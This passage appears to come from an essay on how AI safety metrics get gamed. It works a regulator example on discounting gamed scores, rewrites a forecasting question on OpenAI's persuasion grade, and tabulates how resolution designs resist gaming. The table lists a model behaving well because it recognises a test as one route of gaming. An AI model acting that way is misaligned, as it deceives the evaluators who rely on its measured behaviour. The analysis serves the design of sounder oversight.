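Suppose that m is 1 in their formula, so that a developer's score is η + βγ, and that the natural score η and gaming ability γ are independent, each with a variance of 1. A regulator that gives the score a weight of β estimates η as β times the score. Its average squared error is then

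(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from discounting real differences between developers, and the other is the error from gaming.

| Weight β | Error from discounting real differences | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Taking the score at face value is as bad here as ignoring it. If the weight on the score is re-estimated repeatedly, it ends at 0.68. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because a lower weight also gives developers less reason to game the score.

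The regulator will find this weight hard to keep. Once developers have responded to 0.59, their scores contain less gaming, and a weight of 0.74 predicts η best. If developers expect the regulator to switch, they game more from the start, and the weight returns to 0.68. A law or a published rule can prevent the switch. In this example, keeping the weight at 0.59 reduces error by only about 9% compared with 0.68, and most of the improvement comes from recognising the gaming at all. A regulator would also have to estimate how much developers game, which it usually can't observe.

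### The persuasion question, rewritten

The 2025 Metaculus question about OpenAI's persuasion grade depended entirely on OpenAI. Manheim recommends what he calls pre-gaming, which means imagining how people might game a metric before adopting it. In February 2025, a writer who had done this might have asked instead whether any OpenAI model, released or internal, would meet at least one of these conditions by 31 December:

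- OpenAI reports that the model has reached High for persuasion, or that it cannot rule this out, under the definition in force when the question opened.
- A tester named in the question finds that the model, without safeguards, changes people's opinions on political topics at least as much as professional campaigners do, and that the effect lasts a month.
- A court or public authority finds that someone used the model in a campaign of deception that reached at least a million people.

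A panel of nine people with no shares in OpenAI and no bets on the question would decide by the following March whether the evidence met any condition. It would publish its votes and say which condition applied. The panel would read written evidence and would not talk to the model, because the question is whether the model can change people's minds.

The any-one rule suits this question because a developer would rather avoid a High grade. OpenAI's own report could resolve the question as Yes but not as No. A No would require a named tester to examine the company's strongest model and find that it fell short, with the other conditions also unmet. If OpenAI refused access and nothing else triggered a Yes, the organiser would annul the question. Under these rules, the question could have continued after the grade was dropped in April, with one fewer source of evidence.

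This version would cost far more to settle, because the tester would have to recruit participants and contact them again a month later, and the panel would have to be paid. Traders would wait three months longer for their money. A Yes would also be more likely than under the original wording, because there are more ways to reach it, so forecasters could not just reuse the old estimate of 41%.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each design resists the main routes of gaming. It leaves out underweighting, which weakens the motive for using any of them. It includes secret and renewed tests for comparison.

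| Route of gaming | Secret or renewed tests | Independent measurement | Real-world outcomes | Panel | Any one of several alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | Strong | Some, if the evaluator writes new tests | Strong | Some | Some, unless the training affects every test |
| Behaving well because the model recognises a test | None | Some, if the evaluator can study internal use | Strong | Little | Strong only if one alarm is a real outcome |
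| Choosing the best score, version or harness | Some | Strong, if the evaluator chooses | Strong | Some | Some |
| Reinterpreting a threshold | Little | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| Withholding or delaying results | Little | Some, subject to redactions | Some, if victims report | Little | Strong, if the sources are independent |
| A trader changing the outcome | Little | Some | Weak against real attacks | Some, if members hold no bets | Worse, since one false trigger is enough |
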